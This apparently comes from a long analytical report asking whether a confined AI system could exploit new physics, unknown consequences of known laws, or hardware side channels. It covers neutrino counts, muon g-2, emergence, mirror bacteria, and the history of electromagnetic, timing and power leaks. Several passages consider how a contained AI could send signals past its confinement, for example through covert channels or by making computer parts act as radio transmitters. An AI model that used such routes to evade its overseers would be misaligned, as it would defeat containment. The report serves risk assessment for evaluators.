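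For twenty years, the number of neutrino types measured at LEP was about two standard errors below 3. The discrepancy came from errors in the analysis, which two papers corrected in 2019. To count neutrino types, physicists need to know how many collisions took place, which they worked out from electrons and anti-electrons that glanced off each other at small angles. *Beam-beam effects on the luminosity measurement at LEP* (2019) showed that each bunch of particles pulled the scattered particles from the opposite bunch slightly inwards, which biased the collision count. Janot and Jadach (2019), in *Improved Bhabha cross section at LEP*, then recalculated how often such glancing collisions should happen. The number of neutrino types is now 2.9963 ± 0.0074, half a standard error below 3.

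The count directly limits only what Z bosons decay into. A particle that interacted with electrons through a carrier unrelated to the Z might not change it. Carroll points to other collider searches, which look for collisions where some of the energy seems to vanish. These searches cover much of what the count misses, though their results are not as simple as a single number.

Neutrinos are abundant but interact too weakly to affect everyday objects. Carroll estimates that about 10 trillion of them cross each square centimetre near Earth every second, yet only about one will interact with the atoms of a person's body in a lifetime. An unknown particle would have to interact much more strongly than neutrinos do to affect everyday objects.

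A particle much heavier than 10¹¹ electronvolts could be beyond the reach of today's colliders. But if such particles fill space, the amount of dark matter, the unseen material whose gravity affects galaxies, limits how many there can be. A litre of space near Earth could hold about three particles of 10¹¹ electronvolts each, compared with roughly 2.5 × 10²² molecules in a litre of air.

### A fifth force

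A particle might interact too weakly for any collider to make it, yet still produce a force when many atoms act together. For example, nobody has detected a single graviton, the particle that should carry gravity, but the combined pull of the Earth's atoms keeps people on the ground. The lighter the particle that carries a force, the farther the force can reach.

Experimenters look for a fifth force by measuring tiny forces between objects made of different materials. In a torsion balance, for example, small weights hang from a fine fibre that twists if something pulls on them. Carroll takes the limits from a 2009 review of these and other experiments:

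| Distance | Strongest new force that the experiments allow |
|---|---|
| 1 millimetre or more | less than a thousandth of gravity |
| 0.1 millimetres | weaker than gravity |
| 1 micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) | a billion times gravity, or 10⁻²⁷ of the electromagnetic force |
| the size of an atom | a millionth of the electromagnetic force |

Gravity between small objects is tiny. Two people standing a metre apart attract each other with a force about equal to the weight of 30 micrograms, and a new force at that distance would have to be at least a thousand times weaker. At a micrometre, the leftover electrical forces between atoms would overwhelm even a new force a billion times stronger than gravity.

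Carroll asks whether a new force could move everyday objects, but a confined AI system might only need a force strong enough to carry a signal. The experimental limits on new forces also constrain signaling, because they come from attempts to detect very weak forces. A bystander with a phone could not receive a message sent through a fifth force, because that would take a detector at least as good as those in the experiments that found nothing, or an unusually powerful source.

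### What Carroll leaves open

Carroll does not claim to have a proof, and he denies that physics is nearly finished. Dark matter alone shows that the Core Theory is incomplete, and he expects physicists to find more particles. The deepest theory might not be a quantum field theory.

Discover's *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life* says that the microscopic laws are complete within their range. It does not claim that knowing these laws gives people an understanding of larger things, and it says that reducing a large-scale problem to them may not be the right way to solve it.

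In his paper, he also says that the last discovery in fundamental physics to find a technological use was arguably the pion, a short-lived particle discovered in 1947. Hospitals later tested beams of pions as a cancer treatment. Since then, engineers have found cleverer ways to use particles and forces that physicists already knew, and even quantum computers rely on laws that have been known for more than half a century.

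The word "arguably" is warranted because of neutrinos. Physicists first detected them in 1956 and have since tried using their antiparticles to monitor nuclear reactors. In 2012 a team at Fermilab, an American particle physics laboratory near Chicago, used a neutrino beam to send a one-word message through 240 metres of rock. But the team needed a large accelerator to send it and a detector weighing about 170 tons to receive it. This supports Carroll's explanation of why new particles have so few uses, which is that those left to discover either decay almost at once or interact too weakly to control easily.

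### Locality and natural coefficients

Step 1 of the argument is that everyday laws take the form of an effective field theory. Carroll bases this partly on a result from the physicist Steven Weinberg, who helped create the modern approach to such theories. Weinberg argued that a theory has to look like a quantum field theory at low energies if it meets four conditions. It must obey quantum mechanics and special relativity, it must contain particles at low energies, and experiments far apart must not affect each other, which is a form of locality. Weinberg called the result a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it rigorously.

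An effective field theory treats the force from an object as the sum of the forces from its particles. Carroll says that if locality failed, a force might also depend on how the particles were arranged. The same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce a new force when arranged as a brain but not as a melon. As far as he knows, nobody has studied this possibility carefully. His argument could also fail, he says, if quantum measurements are not entirely random or if the mind is not physical.

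In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, the physicist Don Page (2020) raises the related objection that there is virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is right that nobody has predicted a brain's behaviour from the Core Theory and checked the result. But every test of the atoms in a brain agrees with known physics, and his objection does not show that brains behave differently.

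The objection is weaker for machines. A modern processor contains billions of transistors in an arrangement found nowhere in nature, and engineers predict their behaviour well enough to sell the processors. A force that depended on arrangement would have to be absent from all these devices, or too weak to disturb them, but appear in some design that only an AI system had found. This is possible, but there is no evidence for it.

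The argument also assumes that the numbers *c* in the series are "natural", meaning roughly 1. Physicists expect this but have not derived it, and similar reasoning has failed before. The mass of the Higgs boson and the energy of empty space are both much smaller than physicists would expect from such reasoning.

Here, though, a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose a term with 1/Λ² changed a chemical reaction by one part in a million. Since (*E*/Λ)² is about 10⁻²⁰ for chemistry, its *c* would have to be around 10¹⁴. At 10⁹ electronvolts, the same term would then be 10 billion times larger than the ordinary ones, and physicists would have noticed this in early accelerators. The assumption also failed in the other direction for the Higgs boson and empty space, where the numbers were smaller than expected, whereas this term would need a *c* far larger than expected.

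The calculation still depends on the assumption that corrections grow with energy. In a theory outside this framework, corrections might depend on something else, and some philosophers of physics have focused their criticism on this possibility.

### What philosophers dispute

Many successful theories of the past turned out to be false. Nineteenth-century physicists calculated the behaviour of light very accurately while believing that it travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. Some philosophers infer from such cases that today's successful theories are probably false too, an argument known as the pessimistic meta-induction. A common reply is that scientists keep the parts of old theories that made their predictions succeed, as they kept the equations for light when they abandoned the ether.

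Some philosophers think that effective field theory can identify those parts in advance. *Bottoms Up* (2022), a paper on effective theories in particle physics, reviews their proposals. Porter Williams trusts features of a theory that people can measure or derive in several independent ways. James Fraser relies on the renormalization group, the mathematics that shows how a theory changes with the energy scale. If a feature stays the same whatever physicists assume about high energies, it should survive in later theories.

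Laura Ruetsche, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, criticises this approach in *Renormalization Group Realism* (2018). She argues that the mathematics moves the sceptical possibilities back a level rather than removing them. The renormalization group compares theories within a collection that someone had to choose. According to *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018), Ruetsche suggests that the true high-energy theory might not be a quantum field theory, in which case it would lie outside the collection.

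Ruetsche makes a similar point in another paper, *A Problem of Scale*. Most possible quantum field theories are not renormalizable, which means roughly that physicists would need to measure infinitely many constants to use them at every energy. The Standard Model is renormalizable, and the usual explanation is that the non-renormalizable terms become negligible at low energies. Ruetsche doubts that one essential part of this explanation can do what physicists want it to. *Challenges to Effective Realism* defends the other side, partly with evidence from physics.

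Much of this dispute is about whether fields really exist, which makes no practical difference to an evaluator. An instrumentalist, who regards theories only as tools for prediction, can still accept everything Carroll needs for his argument. *Renormalization for Philosophers* (2014) notes that effective field theory suggests this attitude, because it presents physics as a series of theories, each accurate in one range of energies.

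Ruetsche's criticism matters for conditions that nobody has tested. Carroll expects the Core Theory to work there because every acceptable high-energy theory should look the same at low energies. If the true theory is not among those physicists have considered, the Core Theory might fail there. But the direct evidence from chemistry, electronics and accelerators would remain, so her criticism is a reason for more caution about untested conditions than about an ordinary computer or test tube.

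### Earlier claims that physics was finished

People have thought physics was complete before. *Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a blog post by a computer scientist, suggests that leading thinkers could have said the same thing as Carroll at many points in history, including after Newton. According to Science 2.0's *why physicists are smug*, readers accused Carroll of being as smug as Philipp von Jolly, a German professor who told the young Max Planck in the 1870s that there was little left to discover in physics. Planck took up physics anyway, and in 1900 he started the quantum revolution.

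Carroll replies that anyone can refute him by naming one everyday phenomenon that needs new physics. *We Know All the Laws Underlying Everyday Phenomena* (2010), a sceptical blog post, quotes his claim that finding one would have been incredibly easy a century ago. In 1900 physicists could not explain why the Sun had shone for so long or why atoms were stable. Wilczek's *Future Summary* says that physics then "had a completely different character from what it has today", and that physicists now have precise laws that answer the central questions about what matter is.

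This is a good reply, but nineteenth-century uranium glass shows a gap in it. Before 1896 nobody could have used the glass to refute an overconfident physicist, because nobody had noticed its radiation. The lack of an obvious counterexample is therefore not enough. Evidence from colliders and torsion balances matters more, because physicists designed those experiments to find particles and forces that people would not otherwise notice.

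### An anomaly of a few parts in a billion

Physicists in 1900 could not explain why the Sun shines. By contrast, one of the best-known anomalies of recent decades was a tiny discrepancy between the predicted and measured magnetism of the muon. The muon is a particle like an electron but about 200 times heavier, and it decays after roughly two millionths of a second.

A muon behaves like a small magnet, and a number called *g* describes its strength. In the simplest theory, *g* is exactly 2. In quantum field theory, other particles briefly appear and disappear around the muon, which makes *g* slightly larger. Physicists study the extra part, *a* = (*g* − 2)/2, because every kind of particle contributes to it, including any undiscovered ones. In most theories, a heavy new particle would affect the muon's magnetism about 43,000 times as much as the electron's.

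An experiment at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York measured *a* to about half a part in a million. The result differed from the prediction, and after theorists improved their calculations, the gap was about 3.5 times the combined uncertainty. Many physicists hoped it was the first sign of a new particle. Fermilab built a more precise experiment to find out.

The Fermilab team sent muons around a ring in a very uniform magnetic field. If *g* were exactly 2, each muon's magnetic axis would turn at the same rate as the muon circled the ring. Because *g* is slightly larger, the axis turns faster, gaining about 229,000 full turns a second. The team measured this rate from the particles the muons gave off as they decayed, and measured the field from the behaviour of protons in water.

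The experiment's final result came out in 2025, and *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. Combined with the Brookhaven result, it gives *a* = 0.001165920715, with an uncertainty of 124 parts in a billion. The new measurement agreed with the Brookhaven one, but the prediction had changed by then.

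*The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) puts the prediction at 0.00116592033. The measured value is higher by 38 ± 63 in units of 10⁻¹¹, so the two agree within their uncertainty. The hardest part of the calculation is the effect of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons, that briefly appear around the muon. In 2020 theorists estimated this effect from measurements of electrons colliding with anti-electrons. In 2025 they instead used lattice calculations, which simulate the force between quarks on a grid of points. According to *Precision Muon Physics* (2026), this change raised the estimate from 6,931 to 7,132 in the same units.

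*BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment* (2026) reports an even closer match, with a difference of half the uncertainty. But the question isn't settled. Results from CMD-3, a recent collision experiment, disagree with earlier ones so strongly that Aliberti and colleagues could not combine them. Beltran, Conigli and colleagues calculated a separate, smaller effect of quarks in *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon g-2 from lattice QCD* (2026), and their result differs by 4.6 standard deviations from estimates based on the older collision data. Aguillard and colleagues say physicists need to resolve this before they can firmly compare theory with experiment. The theoretical uncertainty is also about four times the experimental one, so a small effect from new particles could still go undetected.

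If the older estimate were right, the gap between prediction and measurement would be about 2.5 billionths of the muon's total magnetism. In most theories, a new particle that caused this gap would change the electron's magnetism by only about 6 parts in 100 trillion, which is about half the uncertainty of the best measurement. Everyday matter contains electrons but no lasting supply of muons. Even this case, the most favourable to new physics, would therefore give an AI system very little it could use.

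The long disagreement was also mostly about what known laws predict. Theorists had the equations for quarks all along but spent years calculating one number from them.

### Machines that leave the everyday range

Given the evidence, an AI system with only computers, chemicals and ordinary laboratory equipment is very unlikely to be able to use an undiscovered particle or force, so its evaluators have good reason to spend their time on other dangers. This conclusion applies only to unknown laws, not to unknown consequences of known laws or unknown properties of devices.

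It also does not cover every machine that a system might build. Carroll himself thinks new physics is possible above about 10¹¹ electronvolts per collision. The Large Hadron Collider explores those energies, but it needs a ring 27 kilometres around, and nobody could build another one secretly. Smaller machines can also leave the everyday range. Physicists have used powerful lasers to give electrons about 10¹⁰ electronvolts in less than half a metre, which is ten times Carroll's everyday limit but still below the energies at which physicists have thoroughly tested the Core Theory.

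High energy alone does not seem to be dangerous. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, often hit the atmosphere with more energy per collision than the Large Hadron Collider can produce, and the Earth has survived billions of years of this. However, cosmic rays strike at random, so their record is weaker evidence about a machine designed to create a particular extreme condition and keep it going.

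## Known laws with unknown consequences in materials and biology

In 1926, Erwin Schrödinger published the equation that governs ordinary matter. Its only inputs are Planck's constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects, and the masses and electric charges of electrons and nuclei. In *The Theory of Everything*, Laughlin and Pines (2000) give it that name for the everyday world because it covers air, water, rocks, fire and people.

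Kohn (1999), in *Electronic structure of matter*, repeats an old story about the physicist Paul Dirac. After Schrödinger's equation passed its first tests on small systems such as helium, Dirac is said to have declared chemistry finished, then added that the equation was nearly always too complicated to solve. Even if the laws of everyday matter are complete, as Carroll argues, people may not know what those laws imply.

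### More is different

Philip Anderson, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, accepted that simple known laws govern all ordinary matter. But in *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) denied that anyone could therefore start from those laws and work out the rest of the world. He thought each step up, from particles to chemistry to living cells, needs concepts that the level below does not supply.

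His example starts with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen slip through the base to the other side, which it does about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and flips a tenth as often. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride, which is heavier still, flip. A sugar molecule has about 40 atoms and never turns into its mirror image, so the sugar that living things make always twists the same way. The laws treat left and right alike in every case, yet a chemist who works with sugar needs the idea of handedness, which is not in those laws.

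Superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some materials at low temperatures, took much longer to explain. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered it in mercury in 1911, and John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer explained it in 1957. By Anderson's count, physicists had already known all the necessary laws for 30 years.

Laughlin and Pines go further than Anderson. They write that if you are locked in a room with the equation for a system, "you can't figure the rules out in the absence of experiment". If they are right, this severely limits an AI system that has a data centre but no laboratory. They point out that some measurements on large, imperfect samples give exact combinations of constants such as the electron's charge, whereas any practical calculation for so many particles is approximate. The exactness comes from general principles that physicists recognised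 only with the help of experiments.

This history is good evidence about how human physicists have worked, but it doesn't prove that every reasoner would need as much experimental evidence. Theory can also predict effects before anyone observes them, once earlier experiments have supplied the right concept. In 1962 Brian Josephson, a 22-year-old student, predicted that a current would flow between two superconductors through a thin insulating barrier without any voltage, and experimenters confirmed it the next year. Anderson thinks Josephson would probably have missed the effect without the new understanding of superconductors.

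### Why exact calculation fails

One digit per switch is enough to describe a row of ordinary switches. A quantum description of particles that each have two possible states, such as electrons whose spin can point up or down, needs a number for every combination of states. Two particles have four combinations (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), three have eight, and *n* particles have 2<sup>*n*</sup>.

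Describing a general quantum state of ten two-state particles takes 1,024 numbers, and 50 particles take about 10¹⁵. At 266 particles the count passes 10⁸⁰, a common estimate of the number of atoms in the observable universe, and at 300 it is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. A grain of salt contains far more particles than that, roughly 10¹⁸ atoms.

Laughlin and Pines put the practical limit for accurate solutions at about ten particles and say that no computer will ever exceed it. Kohn calls the same obstacle an "exponential wall". He calculates that a molecule with 100 interacting electrons needs 3³⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁴⁰, even with only three numbers for each coordinate of each electron.

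However, a chemist usually needs only a few quantities, such as a molecule's total energy, and not all those numbers. Kohn won his prize for density-functional theory, which works with the density of electrons at each point in space. That density depends on three coordinates however many electrons there are. By the late 1990s the method could handle hundreds or even a thousand atoms, and doubling the number of atoms made the calculation only about four to eight times as long. In the exact description, by contrast, doubling the number of particles squares the count of numbers needed.

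But the method includes a term whose exact form nobody knows, so physicists approximate it and test the approximations against known materials. Laughlin and Pines objected that such methods are least reliable when people need them most, for materials with no precedent and little experimental information. They also thought it absurd to predict what a protein does from the equation. AI systems have since learned to predict the shapes of many proteins, but they learned from a large collection of measured shapes rather than from the equation.

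Quantum computers could also overcome part of this limit, since they store quantum states directly. Preskill (2021) explains in *Quantum computing 40 years later* that the time to simulate *n* two-state particles grows exponentially on an ordinary computer in the hardest cases, but only as a power of *n* on a quantum one. So Laughlin and Pines's claim about future computers was too broad. But Preskill doesn't expect quantum computers to solve the hardest optimisation problems exactly in a reasonable time, and the machines he described in 2021 were too small and error-prone to be very useful.

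### A question that no algorithm can answer in general

Some questions about materials have no general method of solution, however powerful the computer. One concerns the spectral gap, the energy difference between a system's lowest state and the next. The gap largely determines how a material behaves at low temperatures. If it is zero, an arbitrarily small amount of energy can disturb the system.

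*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves that no algorithm can always determine whether there is a gap from the rules by which neighbouring particles interact. The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will eventually stop. The paper shows how to convert any program into a set of interactions on an endless square grid, where the resulting system has a gap if the program stops and no gap if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether there is a gap could therefore also determine whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

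The conversion makes the grid's lowest-energy state contain a record of every step of the program. An extra rule adds a little energy if the record includes the step at which the program stops. One such addition would be too small to matter on a large grid, so the proof uses a pattern of tiles that never repeats but contains squares of ever larger sizes. The program runs along one edge of each square, and the small additions from all the copies add up until they open a gap.

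Such a system can look gapless at every size simulated and then suddenly acquire a gap at a larger size. No algorithm can determine in general the size at which this happens. Physicists often extrapolate from small systems to large ones, which would give the wrong answer for these models.

The result shows much less about real materials. It concerns infinite grids, and a computer could in principle find the gap of any finite sample, though the computation needed grows exponentially, as described above. Cubitt and colleagues call their models highly artificial, with an enormous number of possible states at each point. The proof rules out a single method that works for every model, but it does not show that any particular substance is impossible to analyze.

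The models may also be too delicate to resemble real materials, which always have small imperfections. Angelo Lucia helped extend the proof to one-dimensional chains in 2020. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, found that an arbitrarily small change makes the problem solvable for those chains. The 2020 proof divides the chain into segments and needs certain energies to cancel exactly, leaving an energy bonus that shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer. Adding even a tiny fixed energy penalty at the segment boundaries outweighs the bonus beyond some length, so a computer has to check only a finite number of lengths. It is unclear whether the two-dimensional models are equally fragile, because they depend on a rigid tile pattern rather than one delicate cancellation.

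These limits also apply to a superintelligence, so it can't simply calculate what a new compound will do if nobody else can. It would have to measure the compound, find a good approximation, or notice a clue in existing records that people had missed. The argument about AI therefore depends partly on how people found surprising consequences of known laws, and whether someone could have found them earlier without new experiments.

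### Copper oxides that conduct without resistance

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found signs of superconductivity in an oxide of lanthanum, barium and copper. Its resistance began to fall sharply at about 35 kelvin (35 degrees Celsius above absolute zero). The previous record was 23 kelvin, and many physicists believed that superconductivity could not occur much above 30. Most oxides of this type are poor conductors, so they seemed unlikely superconductors. Early in 1987 other researchers found a related material that superconducts at 93 kelvin, a temperature that can be reached with liquid nitrogen, which is cheap.

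Theory did not predict this. In the 1957 explanation of superconductivity, vibrations of the crystal make electrons pair up, and the pairs move without resistance. Electrons also pair up in the copper oxides, but 40 years after the discovery physicists still don't agree on why. In 2000 Laughlin and Pines doubted that anyone could ever derive the behaviour from the basic equation. Physicists have made some progress since. In 2024, for example, they reported large computer calculations in which a simplified model of the electrons in these materials superconducts. But experiments had already shown that this model was worth studying.

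French chemists had already published part of the evidence. Their 1985 paper described a closely related oxide they had made, including how well it conducted electricity at moderate temperatures. They were not looking for superconductivity and did not cool the oxide far enough to find any. Bednorz read their paper and recognised a promising material. A system that had read the whole literature might have picked out the same compound sooner, but somebody would still have had to cool a sample and measure its resistance.

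Theorists have done better where the older explanation applies. In 2014 they calculated that a compound of hydrogen and sulphur would superconduct at around 200 kelvin under high pressure. The following year, experimenters in Germany reported superconductivity at 203 kelvin and about 1.5 million times atmospheric pressure. So people can use known laws to predict a surprising property, provided they already understand the mechanism.

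### White petunias and silent genes

RNA interference is a process that cells use to switch off particular genes. To use a gene, a cell copies it into a single strand of RNA, which carries the instructions for making a protein. If the cell contains double-stranded RNA with the same sequence, it cuts that RNA into short pieces and uses them to identify and destroy the matching single strands.

The first well-known clue came from petunias. In 1990 Richard Jorgensen and his colleagues reported adding an extra copy of a pigment gene to the plants, hoping for a deeper purple. Many of the flowers came out white or patchy, because adding the gene had somehow shut down both the new copy and the plant's own. In 1995 Su Guo and Kenneth Kemphues injected tiny worms with RNA that should have blocked a gene. It did, but the control RNA, which they expected to have no effect, blocked the gene too.

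Andrew Fire, Craig Mello and their colleagues solved the puzzle in 1998. They suspected that both kinds of RNA had contained traces of double-stranded RNA. When they tested purified samples, single strands had little effect, but a few double-stranded molecules per cell were enough to silence a gene.

Baker's yeast has lost RNA interference, while some of its close relatives still have it. Nobody could have derived this difference from physics alone, even with unlimited computing power, because all of these species obey the same laws. They differ because of their evolutionary history, which researchers can learn only by examining the organisms.

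But most of the evidence was available by 1995. A reader who knew the work on both petunias and worms could have asked what the two had in common and proposed the answer. Testing it would have taken a few injections and some days of watching worms. Of the three cases, this one best supports the claim that an AI system could learn a fact before people do, because the missing step was mostly to connect published results. Even so, the head start would have been a few years, and double-stranded RNA would have remained a guess until someone tested it.

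### Anaesthetics that nobody could explain

On 16 October 1846 William Morton, a dentist, gave ether to a patient at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and a surgeon removed a growth from the man's neck. News of the painless operation spread across the world within months. Yet doctors did not know how ether worked, and scientists still lack a full explanation of general anaesthesia.

Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Charles Overton independently noticed that anaesthetics that dissolve better in olive oil are generally stronger. Cell membranes consist largely of fatty molecules, so for much of the twentieth century many scientists thought that anaesthetics worked by disturbing the membranes. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and William Lieb showed that anaesthetics also act directly on a protein when no membrane is present. Researchers have since identified several proteins in nerve cells that anaesthetics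 affect, and altering some of them makes mice harder to anaesthetise. Scientists still only partly understand how these effects cause a loss of consciousness.

A chemist in 1846 could not have predicted any of this from theory, and even the modern equation would not have helped much. Xenon, for example, is an anaesthetic, although it hardly reacts with anything and nothing about a single xenon atom suggests that breathing the gas would put a person to sleep.

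The evidence for anesthesia, however, had been available for decades. Humphry Davy inhaled nitrous oxide, found that it relieved pain, and suggested in 1800 that surgeons might use it. People later inhaled ether and nitrous oxide at parties, where some of them hurt themselves and felt no pain. Doctors did not act on this evidence until more than 40 years after Davy's suggestion.

Anaesthesia is therefore a real example of a plan that works although nobody can check it by reasoning. A surgeon who read Morton's proposal beforehand could not have worked out that the patient would wake up unharmed. But he could have learned that ether prevents pain through a simple outcome test, by watching one patient or one animal.

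These three discoveries are celebrated, and celebrated discoveries are more surprising than most, so we can't use them to estimate how many similar facts remain. They do suggest that the clues to a major discovery can be public for years before anyone makes it, and that a physical test is still usually necessary before anyone can rely on it.

### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building mirror bacteria, which would be living cells made entirely from mirror images of the usual molecules. They thought nobody would be able to build them for at least another decade.

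Their reasoning starts from the handedness that Anderson described. Living things use sugars of one handedness and, with few exceptions, amino acids of one handedness. The laws that govern chemistry treat left and right almost exactly alike, so a cell built entirely from mirror-image molecules should function much as an ordinary one does. But other organisms' defences depend heavily on recognising molecules by their shape, which would be reversed in mirror bacteria. People, animals and plants might therefore resist these bacteria poorly, and the viruses and predators that normally limit bacteria might not attack them.

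The scientists knew that ordinary bacteria work, and symmetry let them transfer that knowledge to the mirror version without solving any equation for a cell. No similar shortcut could have revealed the copper-oxide superconductors.

They also needed a great deal of experimental knowledge about immune systems. Nielsen makes the related point that biological danger depends on accidents of history as well as physics, since whether something can cause a pandemic depends on what existing immune systems can handle. A mirror bacterium would be dangerous only because life on Earth happened to evolve with one handedness.

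The warning led to action unusually quickly. In 2025 scientists and policy specialists met to discuss it in Paris, Manchester and Singapore, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Researchers found it easier to agree that nobody should build a whole mirror organism than to agree on where the work leading up to one should stop, since some mirror-image molecules could be useful medicines.

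The 2024 warning about mirror cells is encouraging evidence that people can foresee a danger that nobody has observed. Nobody has tested the prediction, however, and the danger could be smaller than the scientists fear. The warning also took a long time. Louis Pasteur discovered in 1848 that molecules can be left- or right-handed, and *Wired* magazine discussed the possible danger of mirror cells in 2010. Several of the scientists who signed the warning had earlier hoped to create such cells themselves. An AI system that put the same published facts together in a week could have foreseen the danger years before they did.

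### How much room is left

By a common rough estimate, 10⁶⁰ small molecules could be suitable as drugs, while chemists have recorded only a few hundred million substances of any kind. Most of the rest are probably of no interest, but nobody could check even a tiny fraction of them. They leave far more room for useful facts that nobody knows than the search for new forces does.

Known laws still set firm limits on what those facts could be. Energy conservation means that no material can release more energy than it contains or takes in, and chemical bonds hold only a few electronvolts each. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4 million joules when it explodes, and a kilogram of hydrogen and pure oxygen releases about 13 million when it burns. Splitting the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 80 trillion. An evaluator can therefore be sure, without testing any compounds, that no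 undiscovered chemical explosive will release nearly as much energy as a nuclear weapon of the same weight. Nor will any new material send a signal faster than light or run a refrigerator without a source of energy. Any future molecular assembler would also have to obey these laws.

Energy conservation is much less reassuring about biology. A single bacterium contains almost no energy, but it can multiply by taking food from its surroundings, as the fire on Nielsen's imaginary planet spreads by burning the sand. A small amount of a substance can also have a large effect on a body or brain, which already has its own energy supply. A few grams of ether vapour can make an adult unconscious, and a surgeon could not have predicted this by calculating the energy in the vapour.

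## The record of hardware flaws found long after deployment

An AI system could look for unknown consequences of known physical laws in the computer it runs on. The computer is a physical object with properties that its designers left out of their description. People have been finding such properties for about 80 years, so there is a record of how long they stayed hidden and who found them.

### A computer as a stack of layers

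Nobody can think about all of a processor's transistors at once, so engineers divide a computer into layers. At the bottom, transistors switch currents on and off. Groups of transistors form logic gates, which combine ones and zeros. Gates form circuits that add numbers or store data, and these circuits carry out the processor's instructions. An operating system such as Windows uses the instructions to run several programs at once and isolate them from one another.

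Engineers who work on one layer of a computer system rely on a written description of the layer below and assume it is accurate. A programmer who stores the number 7 in memory expects to read 7 later, without considering how many electrons hold it there. This division of labour lets a program from 2005 run on a chip from 2025, but it also makes the security rules in one layer depend on the layers below behaving as described. For example, an operating system can forbid one program from changing another's data, but the rule works only if the memory chips store each bit separately.

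The description leaves out most of what the physical machine does. For an adding circuit, it gives the correct sum for every pair of numbers, but the actual circuit also takes time, draws current, warms up and gives off faint radio waves. Any of these effects that reveals information the designers meant to hide is called a side channel. Physical effects can also cause faults, in which a disturbance changes the data and the machine no longer matches its description.

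### Spikes on an oscilloscope

According to *TEMPEST*, a formerly secret history by the National Security Agency, a researcher at Bell Telephone Laboratories was testing a machine in 1943 that enciphered teleprinter messages for the American armed forces. Each time the machine moved forward a step, an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed an electrical spike. He examined the spikes and found that he could read the original message from them.

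The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could do this outside a laboratory. Bell's engineers set up their equipment about 80 feet from a Signal Corps code room in New York, across the street, and recorded signals for an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the secret text. Bell then built a shielded version of the machine, but the shielding trapped heat and made repairs difficult. The Signal Corps rejected it and instead told commanders to control an area about 100 feet across around their equipment.

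After the war, most people involved returned to civilian life, and the Army dispersed or destroyed the files. The problem was apparently forgotten until 1951, when the CIA rediscovered it in the same type of machine and read messages about a quarter mile down the signal line. American engineers then tested their other cipher machines and found that all of them radiated. They also found that the voltage on a machine's power line varied with how many of its rotors were moving, and that a microphone in the room could pick up revealing sounds.

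The Soviet Union may have known too. In 1954 it published limits on radio interference that were much stricter for teleprinters than for industrial motors, even though teleprinters interfered less.

In 1985 Wim van Eck, who worked in a research laboratory of the Dutch post and telephone service, brought the problem to public attention with *Electromagnetic Radiation from Video Display Units*. The signal inside a computer display of that time closely resembled a television broadcast, so an ordinary television with about $15 of extra parts could show a copy of the screen. He estimated that this would work from up to about a kilometre away for a display in a plastic case and 200 metres for one in metal. Dutch radio inspectors had received complaints from television viewers who were accidentally picking up a nearby travel agency's screen.

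Van Eck wrote that defence specialists had known about the problem for over twenty years, while civilian experts assumed that such eavesdropping required very sophisticated equipment. Every display he tested met the proposed limits on radio interference. Those limits were meant to protect radio and television reception, so the tests measured only the strength of the emissions and not the information in them. An outcome test can therefore miss a flaw even when its instruments detect the effect, if the evaluator compares the reading with a limit meant for something else.

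Later researchers have sent such signals deliberately. Since 2014 Mordechai Guri, at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, has written programs that make ordinary computer parts, such as a display cable, act as radio transmitters. Yudkowsky's noughts-and-crosses player, which turns its transistors into a radio, is therefore not entirely fanciful. But these signals usually carry data slowly and travel only a few metres, and they are useful only if someone nearby has a suitable receiver and knows what to listen for.

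### Time and power

The mathematical description of a cipher gives an output for each key and message, but not how long the calculation takes. This time can matter, as it does for a simple password checker that compares letters one by one and stops at the first mistake. A guess with the correct first letter takes slightly longer to fail, so someone who can time the replies can find an eight-letter password one letter at a time, with at most 26 × 8 = 208 guesses. Someone who learns only whether each guess is right might need 26⁸ guesses, or about 209 billion.

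In 1996 Paul Kocher, an American cryptographer, showed that a similar problem affected common forms of public-key encryption, which lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The calculations took slightly different times for different keys, so someone who timed them could learn about the key. Programmers could fix this by making the calculation take the same time for every key or by disguising the numbers in it.

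Three years later, Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun published a method that measured a chip's power use instead. A transistor draws extra current when it switches, so the chip's power use depends slightly on the data it is processing. They applied the method to smart cards, which have a chip for payments or identification.

Averaging many measurements of a card's power use can reveal a key, even when each measurement contains much more noise than useful signal. Averaging reduces the noise by a factor of the square root of the number of measurements. If the noise is 100 times as strong as the signal in one measurement, it is equal to the signal after averaging 10,000 measurements and a tenth as strong after averaging a million.

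Neither idea was entirely new. In 1973, the computer scientist Butler Lampson explained how a program barred from communicating could still send a message by varying how heavily it used the computer. The power method also resembles what American engineers had seen in the power lines of their cipher machines by the mid-1950s.

### Work that a processor throws away

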